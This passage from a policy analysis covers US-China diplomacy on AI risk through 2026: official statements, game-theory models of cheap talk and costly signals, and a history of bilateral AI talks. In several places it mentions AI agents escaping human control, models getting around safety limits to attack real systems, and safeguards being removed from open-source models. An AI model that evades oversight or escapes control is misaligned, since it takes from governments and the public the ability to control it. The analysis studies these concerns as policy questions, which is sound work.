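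Scholars who write about dialogue tend to favor it, so these four may not be typical. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) covers a wider range of Chinese opinion and finds more skepticism about slowing AI development than outright rejection. In conversations, some influential members of the policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI so that safeguards can keep up.

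People in the industry sound less worried. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and said its developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks", Mint reported. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, which sounds a lot like the trend TC260 wants people to watch.

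### What Washington says

Trump has said less about loss of control, and his statements are inconsistent. In September 2026 he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a myth and rejected calls to slow down, according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*. After meeting Xi in Washington that month, he said that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, and that he and Xi had not discussed AI for very long, according to Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*.

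At a campaign rally in Arizona on October 14, Trump said that superintelligence could become "too 'super'" and that people had to keep an eye on it. In Shenzhen in November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The next day, Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails".

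These remarks are more consistent than they first seem, because Trump objects to anything that might threaten the United States' lead, but not to watching for trouble. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the White House obtained a voluntary safety commitment on September 29 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and others. 1news.az reported that the companies promised to monitor their models internally, accept independent audits and set up oversight committees on their boards.

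Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has been more specific. In May, he said the two countries would draw up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). By September, after the Hugging Face break-in in July, he was also talking about uncontrollable AI agents, though the timing may be a coincidence. In November, he also talked about human involvement in military decisions. He said the United States could hold such talks because it was ahead, and that it would put American values into the rules for AI and take them to the rest of the world.

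Members of Congress have no common view. Ted Cruz and Mike Johnson both treat China as the main danger. At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill in September to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for anyone who worked on it, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. One senator's draft is weak evidence of what Congress would pass. The MATCH Act, which a House committee had already advanced by May, dealt with China's access to chipmaking machines.

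### Which dangers each side names

The Qiushi essay covers three of the four dangers in a single paragraph: models that slip out of human control, criminals who used AI to attack water and power systems in several cities in 2026, and military software whose misjudgments could rapidly escalate a conflict. On the fourth, domination, the essay criticizes rich countries for owning most of the world's large models and shutting others out, which is a milder fear than conquest.

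Bessent has also touched on all four, but over six months and in a different order. He first mentioned terrorists and criminals, then runaway agents, then military decisions. He treated the American lead as the condition for any talks, and Trump mostly discusses that lead.

The two governments' concerns overlap most clearly on misuse. Since September 2026 both have also named AI agents that escape control as a risk, but they may not mean the same thing by it. Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as a powerful technology that standards and state oversight can keep in check, The Standard reports. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that experts in the two countries "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. The difference matters because a government that sees loss of control as an engineering fault has less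 reason to restrain its AI development.

Surveys don't show how far the two countries differ. In the best-known one, Grace and colleagues questioned thousands of AI researchers. More than half saw a significant chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, according to Noahpinion. The median estimate was between 5% and 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the average was between 15% and 20%. These figures don't separate Chinese researchers from American ones, and researchers don't set policy. In a flash poll at a Yale event in September 2026, 93% of attendees, most of them chief executives, called AI safety threats real, according to Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*. Those threats could be anything from fraud to extinction. Asking officials in both capitals the same question would be more useful,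 though few in Beijing would feel free to answer frankly.

### Concern or bargaining

A skeptic in Washington might say that China talks about AI safety to gain international standing and end export controls. There is evidence for this. The framework came out less than two weeks before Xi's state visit, with an English translation that Mint describes as clearly aimed at Western readers. TC260 and the Qiushi article both complain about export controls when discussing safety, and the Global Times editorial calls cooperation imperative while attacking the controls. Fudan University describes chips as the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. China also founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in 2026, which gives it a central place in global rule-making.

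The timing of the framework proves little, though, because all three editions came out in September. Chinese officials also raise the danger at home, where doing so wins them no chips. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, warned on September 1 about models that get around their safety limits and attack real systems. The framework also contains an admission that doesn't help China's bargaining position. TC260 writes that users can remove the safeguards on open-source models, which are China's specialty, and that nobody can then repair every copy. It criticizes closed models too.

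Both readings could be true, since a government that feared AI and was behind in it would want safety talks and better chips.

American statements deserve the same suspicion. Trump's dismissal of extinction serves American interests, because the usual remedy for loss of control is to slow down, and the leading country would lose the most by doing so. Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors also suits the United States. A deal to keep powerful models away from terrorists would leave both governments free to use them, and would most restrict Chinese companies that let anyone download their models. Bessent may still be sincere, since terrorists with frontier AI would endanger everyone. Trump's "too super" remark may be better evidence of concern because it weakens his own case for speed, although he was half joking when he made it at a rally.

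### What each government has done

Actions would be better evidence than more statements of whether a government really fears losing control of AI. A government that does would put binding rules on its own labs that apply while companies are still training models or using them internally. Such rules would slow its own companies down, so a government that only wanted chips or prestige would have little reason to accept them.

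Neither government has gone that far, but China is closer to binding law on agents. In the May policy, Chinese officials told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse says would be the first in the world. In August, Sun Xiaobo, a senior Foreign Ministry official, said China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

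The American commitment of September provides for more oversight inside the companies, through audits and internal monitoring, but they can withdraw from it. Trump also signed an executive order that day, giving regulators 60 days to define "super intelligence" as part of an effort to bring state rules under federal oversight, ChinaTechNews reported. Defining the term does not by itself restrict anyone. Dario Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI labs during training, but neither government requires it.

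China's standard for AI agents may be the next test of how concerned its government is about losing control of AI. If the final version covers systems that labs use internally as well as products they sell, it will be stronger evidence of concern than anything Xi has said about human control.

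## How talks can change what a rival believes

Washington learns little when Xi calls for human control of AI, because a Chinese government that meant to race would call for it too. Beijing has the same problem with American assurances. Economists call such statements cheap talk, meaning that they require no sacrifice, bind nobody and can't be verified. Cheap talk can still be useful when the speaker wouldn't want the listener to believe the statement if it were false.

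### When a promise carries no information

In the high-risk version of the earlier game, a state does best to hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose Beijing promises to hold back. If it means the promise, it wants Washington to believe it and hold back too. If it secretly plans to race, it still wants Washington to believe it, because racing gets it a better result when Washington holds back. Beijing would make the promise in both cases, so Washington can't tell from the promise whether Beijing means it.

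The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Many economists had assumed that two players will keep an agreement without enforcement if neither would gain by breaking it alone. Farrell and Rabin retold Aumann's counterexample in *Cheap Talk* (1996) as a story about two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing, while the other has the rabbits to herself and gets 8.

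Artemis says she will hunt stag. If she thinks Calliope believes her, she does best to keep her word, because she would get 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting rabbits. Farrell and Rabin call a message like this self-committing. But Artemis would also want Calliope to believe it if she planned to hunt rabbits, since she would then get 8 instead of 7. A message is self-signaling if the sender wants it believed only when it is true, so this one is not. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

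Farrell and Rabin found this argument forceful but suspected that talk would still help a good deal in getting both hunters to choose stag. If Artemis says she will hunt stag and expects Calliope to believe her, her best choice is to hunt stag, so she has no reason to lie unless she has already decided to hunt rabbits. Farrell had suggested earlier that Aumann's criticism is compelling when players choose before they talk, but much less clear when they talk first.

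*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this on students in Barcelona, who played for small sums and changed partners every round. In some sessions, one player in each pair first marked their intended move on a slip of paper. One version of the game requires the same two-thirds confidence as the high-risk race. Both players cooperated 84% of the time with a message and 21% without one.

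The order mattered, as Farrell had suspected. In a version of the game that required more confidence, both players cooperated in 88% of rounds when the sender wrote the message before choosing, but in only 38% when the sender had already chosen. Without messages, the figure was 13%. Of the six groups behind the 38% figure, two cooperated almost completely and two hardly at all.

Another experiment gives Aumann more support. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), both players could send messages. According to Charness, they announced the cooperative choice 81% of the time but made it only 42% of the time, up from 19% without talk. Charness repeated the game with one-way written messages, and 84% of pairs cooperated. Nobody has fully explained the difference. Both sides send messages in government talks, so the experiment with less cooperation may be the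 closer parallel.

Promises are much less effective in a prisoner's dilemma like the low-risk race. When Charness's students played one, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about a tenth of those kept the promise. Their partners mostly didn't believe the promises.

If these results apply to governments at all, talks about restraint are more likely to succeed before the two sides commit to racing, and have almost no chance if either side thinks the risk is low.

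### What makes a signal costly

In practice, a government doesn't know which game its rival thinks they are playing. In 2000, the political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled how states reassure each other under this uncertainty. In his model, a trustworthy state would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it, while an untrustworthy state has the opposite preference. In an AI race, a state might be untrustworthy in this sense because it wants to dominate or because it thinks the danger is small.

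A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would be less willing to take. Suppose Washington thinks there is an even chance that Beijing will hold back, as if 50 of 100 possible Chinese governments were trustworthy. If all 100 would issue the same statement about human control, the statement does not change the odds. But suppose Beijing does something that 90% of the trustworthy governments would do and only 30% of the others. Then 45 trustworthy governments and 15 untrustworthy ones would act, so the probability that Beijing is trustworthy rises to 45 in 60, or 75%, which is above the two-thirds that Washington needs.

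If Beijing had the chance to act and didn't, only 5 of the remaining 40 governments would be trustworthy, so the probability that Beijing is trustworthy would fall to 12.5%. One act of this strength raises Washington's trust to two-thirds only if that trust started at 40% or higher. Beijing also needs a reason to trust Washington, since even a trustworthy state races if it expects its rival to race.

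Kydd's model is one way to explain a gap like the one between 90% and 30%. In it, the two states meet twice, the second time usually over something more important. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a version with simple payoffs. A trustworthy state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting its rival, and for an untrustworthy state these payoffs are reversed. Either kind loses 1 if its rival exploits it, and both get 0 if neither cooperates. The payoffs in the first meeting are multiplied by s, which sets how much is at stake there compared with the second.

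If s, the stakes of the first meeting relative to the second, is too low, an untrustworthy state cooperates at first to win confidence, then cheats when more is at stake. If s is too high, even a trustworthy state is afraid to go first. Let t be each state's initial belief that the other is trustworthy. When t is below one-half, these payoffs imply that only trustworthy states cooperate in the first meeting if s is between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). With t at one-third, the stakes of the first meeting have to be between two-thirds and twice those of the second. With t at 10%, the range is only 20% to 25%. As Kydd emphasized, there is always some first step that would reveal a trustworthy state, but at low trust the range is too narrow for any foreign ministry to measure the stakes precisely enough to find that step.

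That resembles the objection of offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other. They think real-world signals are nearly always either too easy to fake to be believed or too dangerous to send. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) offers a formal model in support of this view. But Yoder and Haynes point out that states in the model can only talk, so it doesn't refute Kydd's argument about acts that an untrustworthy state would hesitate to take.

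Yoder and Haynes also tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. The computer gave each player trustworthy or untrustworthy payoffs and told each player how likely their partner was to be trustworthy. As Kydd predicted, cooperation was better evidence of trustworthiness when the stakes were higher. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first stakes were intermediate.

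But players cooperated much less than the model predicts. When they began with a one-third chance of meeting a trustworthy partner, 60% to 80% of the trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. Kydd had argued that low initial trust need not prevent reassurance, but in the laboratory it often did. Talks might therefore be useful even if they prove nothing, because a government that starts with a little more trust might be willing to take the first real step.

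### Signals from a state that may soon be stronger

AI makes reassurance harder than in Kydd's basic model, because the balance of power might change between the time a country signals its good intentions and the time it is tempted to break its word. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government could behave well for years, then break its word once it had an overwhelming lead. A penalty that looks enormous today might also seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

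Suppose that in the worked example, this patience leads 60% of untrustworthy governments to perform the reassuring act, instead of 30%. The act then raises the probability from 50% to 60%, which isn't enough.

Patell and Guest also worry that intentions change. New leaders take office, and the same leaders may want different things once they have unprecedented power. Still, Patell and Guest think reassurance is feasible if rivals are unsure whether such a lead is possible, whether the United States would get one, and whether it would abuse it. The United States would then only need to make its rivals confident enough not to attack first, and it might need to do so only for a while if those rivals expected to catch up.

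### Small steps without a treaty

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical way to start. One side announces a modest conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule, and invites the other to respond in a way of its own choosing. It doesn't bargain over the step beforehand, and it keeps enough weapons to deter an attack. If the other side responds, the next step is larger. If the other side takes advantage, the first side answers firmly but no more forcefully than it has to.

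In June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. That August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. The example is encouraging, but the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers only months before, so it is hard to tell how much the announcement contributed to the treaty.

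Osgood wanted the early steps to be safe, but Kydd's model implies that a very safe step reveals very little. A government would not reassure its rival by delaying a training run that its engineers had already postponed, but a 60-day delay to a run that was ready to start might help, if the rival could tell that the delay was real.

The INF Treaty of 1987, negotiated under the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, eliminated the superpowers' intermediate-range missiles. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) include proposals, mostly Soviet, for even more intrusive inspections and deeper cuts than the treaty contained. A Soviet government that planned to cheat would have had good reason not to make these proposals.

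### Why defensive acts can look hostile

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in the 1970s why states that want only to be safe can still frighten each other. Many of the weapons that protect a country can also be used to attack its neighbor. The neighbor can't be sure what the country intends, so it arms too, which seems to confirm the first country's fears. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Jervis thought it was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when nobody could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

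AI looks bad on the second count, because its peaceful and hostile uses are hard to tell apart. An American company that trains a model to find flaws in American software has also built a tool for finding flaws in Chinese software. A large data center looks the same from a satellite whether it is running hospital research or a cyberattack. The American chip rules of November 2026 can also be read two ways, as protection or as an attempt to hold China down.

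People also seem quicker to notice threats than reassurance. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents took the mobilization of a small part of a foreign army as good evidence of hostility, but didn't see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If officials think the same way, a government needs to do more to reassure a rival than to alarm it.

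*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) studies motivated reasoning about costly signals. Motivated reasoning is the habit of accepting evidence that suits one's existing views and finding reasons to doubt the rest. A hawk and a dove may therefore disagree about whether a rival's conciliatory act was costly at all.

Hawks and doves could disagree about a gesture even if neither is biased. Suppose a hawk in Washington starts out 20% confident that Beijing is trustworthy and a dove starts at 60%, and both think 90% of trustworthy governments and 30% of others would make the gesture. The dove rises to 82% and is ready to hold back. The hawk rises to 43% and isn't. If the hawk also suspects a trick, and thinks 60% of untrustworthy governments would make the same gesture, the hawk rises only to 27%. One gesture is therefore unlikely to win over a divided government, and if it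 persuades only doves, its effect may not survive the next election.

### Leaders who trust each other

Some scholars think personal contact can build trust in ways that formal signals can't. The political scientist Marcus Holmes argues that leaders who meet face to face pick up evidence of sincerity that they would miss in a letter or cable. Nicholas Wheeler, who studies trust between enemies, emphasizes the bonds such meetings can create. In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine examine the INF Treaty as a case in which leaders accepted vulnerability.

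Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev held four summits between 1985 and 1988. Between summits, Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, kept working on the relationship. One of his favorite sayings was "Trust is the coin of the realm." According to the historian Kieninger, Shultz treated arms control as a continuous way to build confidence, and he wanted working relations that officials could rely on in a crisis.

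Skeptics reply that leaders often misjudge each other. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Adolf Hitler in September 1938 and left believing Hitler would keep his word. Six months later German troops marched into Prague. Meetings also help leaders who lie well, and a sincere leader may lose power or fail to control the army.

The INF case can't settle the argument, because the summits and the Soviet concessions happened in the same period. Gorbachev's offers would have been informative even if he and Reagan had never met, but Reagan might then have dismissed them. The treaty lasted until 2019, long after both men had left office, so it can't have depended on their friendship alone.

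Personal trust probably helps most in a crisis, when a president has to decide within hours whether to believe an explanation. It is a weaker basis for a promise about AI that has to hold for a decade. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so Xi has to consider who the next president will be.

### What talks can do besides reassure

Talks can be useful even where neither side believes the other's promises. As the game showed, governments that revise their estimates of the danger may change course without trusting each other any more. Farrell and Rabin explain when talk about facts is credible. If a job applicant and an employer both want the applicant in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie about her ability. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, the employer can't rely on what she says about it. When their interests partly overlap, the employer can often believe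 her rough account of her ability, but not a precise one.

Governments comparing estimates of AI risk would each like to know if the other has found a real danger, but each might also gain by frightening the other into slowing down more than the evidence justifies. So Beijing might believe a broad American warning that AI agents are becoming hard to control, but ignore a precise figure for the chance of catastrophe. Test results that Chinese scientists could reproduce would be more convincing than either.

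Even an honest warning requires a common vocabulary. Farrell and Rabin assume that the players share a language rich enough to make themselves understood, and on AI the two governments don't quite have one. Without an agreed definition of "loss of control", they could sign a promise to prevent it and mean different things. Talks could help settle such definitions, because neither side has much reason to lie about what it means by a word.

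Rivals also share an interest in agreeing on whom to call in an emergency, because both want the call to get through. CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, notes that the United States benefited from the direct line to Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It also recommends discussing signals with rival countries in advance, so that each side understands the other's. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) surveys models in which public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can trap states in conflict. This gives rivals some reason to discuss their misunderstandings openly.

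Finally, a government that makes a public promise risks its reputation if it breaks it. How useful the promise is depends on who would punish the government for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments might, but their anger would matter less to a country that had already pulled far ahead.

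Markets can sometimes make talk costly more quickly. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* models how leaders who intend to cooperate can reveal it by saying so, because competing firms make costly adjustments in anticipation. If a president announced an AI pause and chipmakers canceled factories that afternoon, the announcement would no longer be cheap talk, but investors would have to believe it first.

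### AI acts that would count as costly signals

CSET sorts costly signals by when the cost falls. A government can risk a penalty for breaking its word, pay up front, pay in installments, or pay up front and recover the money later. But an expensive act is a good signal only if it costs a hostile state more than a cautious one. CSET's examples include large investments in testing facilities, which a government bent on racing might build anyway to get more reliable AI. These acts would be more revealing:

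- A binding law that covers the AI systems labs use internally. The government would have to repeal it in public to escape it.
- A pause of fixed length in the largest training runs, especially by the country that is ahead. The leader would lose time it couldn't get back, which matters most to a state that hopes to turn its lead into domination.
- Permanent accounting for the use of AI chips in large data centers. A state that planned a secret training run would lose a place to hide it, while a state with no such plan would give up mainly money and some privacy.
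- Prompt disclosure of a serious accident at one of its own labs. The government would embarrass itself and might expose a weakness, so one that saw the other side purely as an enemy would rather keep quiet.
- A Chinese decision not to release the weights of a model with dangerous skills. Chinese companies would lose users abroad. The signal would be much weaker if the government kept the model for its own hackers, since a hostile state would be happy to do that.

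## The record of official US-China talks on AI

As far as anyone outside the two governments can tell, official talks have not yet led either country to take any of these steps. Between November 2023 and November 2026, American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at five meetings and their officials held two sessions on it, though the talks lapsed for about two years within that period. The talks produced a statement about nuclear weapons, a standing dialogue, and a plan for an incident channel, which is an agreed line through which governments notify or question each other about a dangerous AI event.

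### Woodside, November 2023

The official talks began with a summit in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023, where Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should discuss AI. Biden stressed that the two countries were competitors and that the United States would keep investing in its own strength, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), is two sentences long and gives no date, participants or agenda for the talks.

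The White House was a little more specific, saying the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve safety through government talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found the Chinese version vaguer and called the agreement a "modest deliverable".

Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, privately seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI, according to a May 2026 Los Angeles Times story, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Jake Sullivan, who had been Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that both men understood the need for some cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans did and expected a long process.

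### Geneva, May 2024

The first session took place six months later. American officials said beforehand that it would produce no joint statement and no "deliverables" (Capelouto, 2024, *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals*). They wanted to explain why China's AI development worried Washington. A China specialist at Carnegie thought Beijing wanted to look like a responsible power that could help lead the world on AI rules.

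On May 14, about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours at a Geneva hotel, The Japan Times reported. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, which also included Commerce Department officials. China sent people from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024).

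The Chinese team was less technical than that list suggests. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led it, and the offices that usually negotiate on AI governance did not, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter post *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The post infers that Beijing saw the talks, like earlier climate talks, mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship. Washington, which put its National Security Council in charge, saw them as a way to manage specific dangers.

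The two teams wanted to discuss different things. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a similar account, saying the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and soon turned to export controls. All four are anonymous, and the former officials the newspaper quotes by name are American, so the account may be one-sided.

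The reasons for the Chinese officials' reaction are open to dispute. Sullivan says that the Chinese government tends to see a trap in any American proposal to limit a technology, and that Chinese leaders were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. China was concentrating on using AI in factories and other industries, so discussing the loss of control of much more powerful systems seemed largely irrelevant to its plans.

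Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that China is behind because it can't keep up, not by choice. This is a fair point about the people who run China's AI labs, but it explains less about what happened in Geneva, because diplomats who specialize in North America may know much less about AI than the engineers do.

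The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive", and China called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But the Americans also said they had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and the Chinese said they had objected strongly to American restrictions on their AI industry. China also wanted the United Nations to play the central role in setting global rules, a position the United States did not endorse.

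It isn't clear how far the two sides discussed nuclear weapons. The Japan Times reported that both stressed that they wanted to prevent nightmares such as a nuclear war started by a computer. A Reuters report in Asia Financial, *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, says the Geneva talks are not believed to have touched on nuclear launch decisions. Both reports could be right if the subject came up as a general fear and nobody proposed a rule.

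The two governments later agreed to arrange a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. That round had not taken place when Biden left office.

### Lima, November 2024

Biden met Xi for the last time on November 16, 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, after Donald Trump had won the election to succeed him. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders agreed that people must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

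China had never said this before, KIOS reported, and Beijing's official summary of the meeting made the same point about nuclear weapons. Even one sentence was a small concession, because Washington had been pressing Beijing for months to discuss nuclear arms at all. A brief round of official nuclear talks had stalled, and the Pentagon expected China's arsenal to grow from 500 warheads to more than 1,000 by 2030.

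The White House text of the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as an accord to keep AI out of their command and control. If an AI system read the radar data, concluded that missiles were on the way and recommended a launch within six minutes, a president could order the launch without breaking the statement, because a person would have made the decision. The text doesn't define human control or provide any way to check it.

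The statement also required almost no concession, since a government that never meant to let a machine launch its missiles gives up nothing by saying so. It could still be useful as a first agreement that officials might build on. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

It is hard to say whether the seven hours of talks in Geneva helped produce the sentence. The White House presented it as building on the earlier AI dialogue and on the two countries' support for each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. But the White House had an incentive to credit its own diplomacy, and if the Geneva talks did skip nuclear launch decisions, their link to the sentence is weak.

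The Geneva dispute continued in Lima. Xi spent much of his opening remarks on competition in technology and criticized the American policy of "small yard, high fences", which means strict controls on a short list of sensitive technologies. Sullivan said Biden's team was urging the incoming administration to keep those controls. The two sides could evidently agree on a statement that required no concessions without first settling their dispute over chips.

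### The gap under Trump

Sullivan advised Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue. He told the Los Angeles Times that the new administration took a much more laissez-faire view of AI and "didn't seem particularly interested". The two governments' discussions about AI came to focus on chips and computing power instead.

The two countries were also moving apart on how the world should govern AI. In the fall of 2025, Trump met Xi in South Korea, where they agreed to roll back some trade and technology controls for a year. Trump left before the APEC summit. Xi stayed and used it to promote a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set rules for AI, while the United States rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies, according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). APEC's members, including both countries, approved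 a pact on AI at the summit, but this was very different from the two rivals discussing their own most dangerous systems.

The newsletter post *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes the whole period after Geneva as a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety. The freeze happened because a new president had other priorities, not because of an AI incident.

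### Beijing, May 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model revived the subject in the spring of 2026, when it proved so good at breaking into computer systems that it alarmed both governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, shaken by a meeting with the heads of large American banks about their weak points, advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, a senior official said the White House wanted a channel of communication with China on AI like those it had in other fields.

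Aalok Mehta, who runs an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers favored formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. On May 19, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs noted that the White House had not formally announced such a dialogue by then. The American account came from television interviews. Asked on Fox News about guardrails, Trump said "That could be", but added that they were hard to put up while the two countries were competing. Bessent told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking".

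Bessent also ranked the planned talks on AI protocols among the visit's three most important achievements. Specialists in US-China technology relations were more doubtful. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Fudan University in Shanghai was more positive, crediting the visit with moving the two countries' discussion of AI into a more pragmatic framework.

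### New York, September 2026

In July, news leaked that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. They would be the first on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators suggested the Americans wanted to talk because they feared China was gaining the upper hand. Trump had called fears of extinction from AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and the Chinese leadership had dismissed similar warnings from Dario Amodei of Anthropic as fearmongering to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

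Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on September 20. The meeting was mostly about trade, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also attended. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contains one sentence on AI: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." It mentions no AI specialist on either side.

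China's commerce ministry later described this as the first session of a new AI dialogue led by He and Bessent under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. At the meeting, the Americans proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xi's main requests that week included looser controls on chips, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

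The advantage of putting trade officials in charge is that Bessent and He meet often and have the confidence of their presidents, while some officials who understand how to test AI models do not. The drawback is that AI safety becomes one item in a long negotiation over tariffs, farm goods and rare earths, so a collapse in the trade talks could also end the AI dialogue. The arrangement also makes it easier for either side to ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety.

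### Washington, September 2026

Xi arrived in Washington three days later. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". A few hours later, Xi stood next to Trump and called for keeping AI under human control. He also told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and guard against misuse together, which differs from leaving policy where it is.

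By the end of the visit, the governments had agreed on a standing AI dialogue and an incident channel. China also announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

Trump quickly described the limits, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country that is ahead doesn't open up its work to its rival. He put the American lead at a year or more, which is longer than most outside measurements suggest.

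The two governments published separate texts. The White House wording below comes from its fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The last two rows cover the November meeting in Shenzhen. Much of the American version of that meeting comes from a television interview.

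| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status in September | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
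| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it | Not among the eight points; China "respects the US side's wording" |
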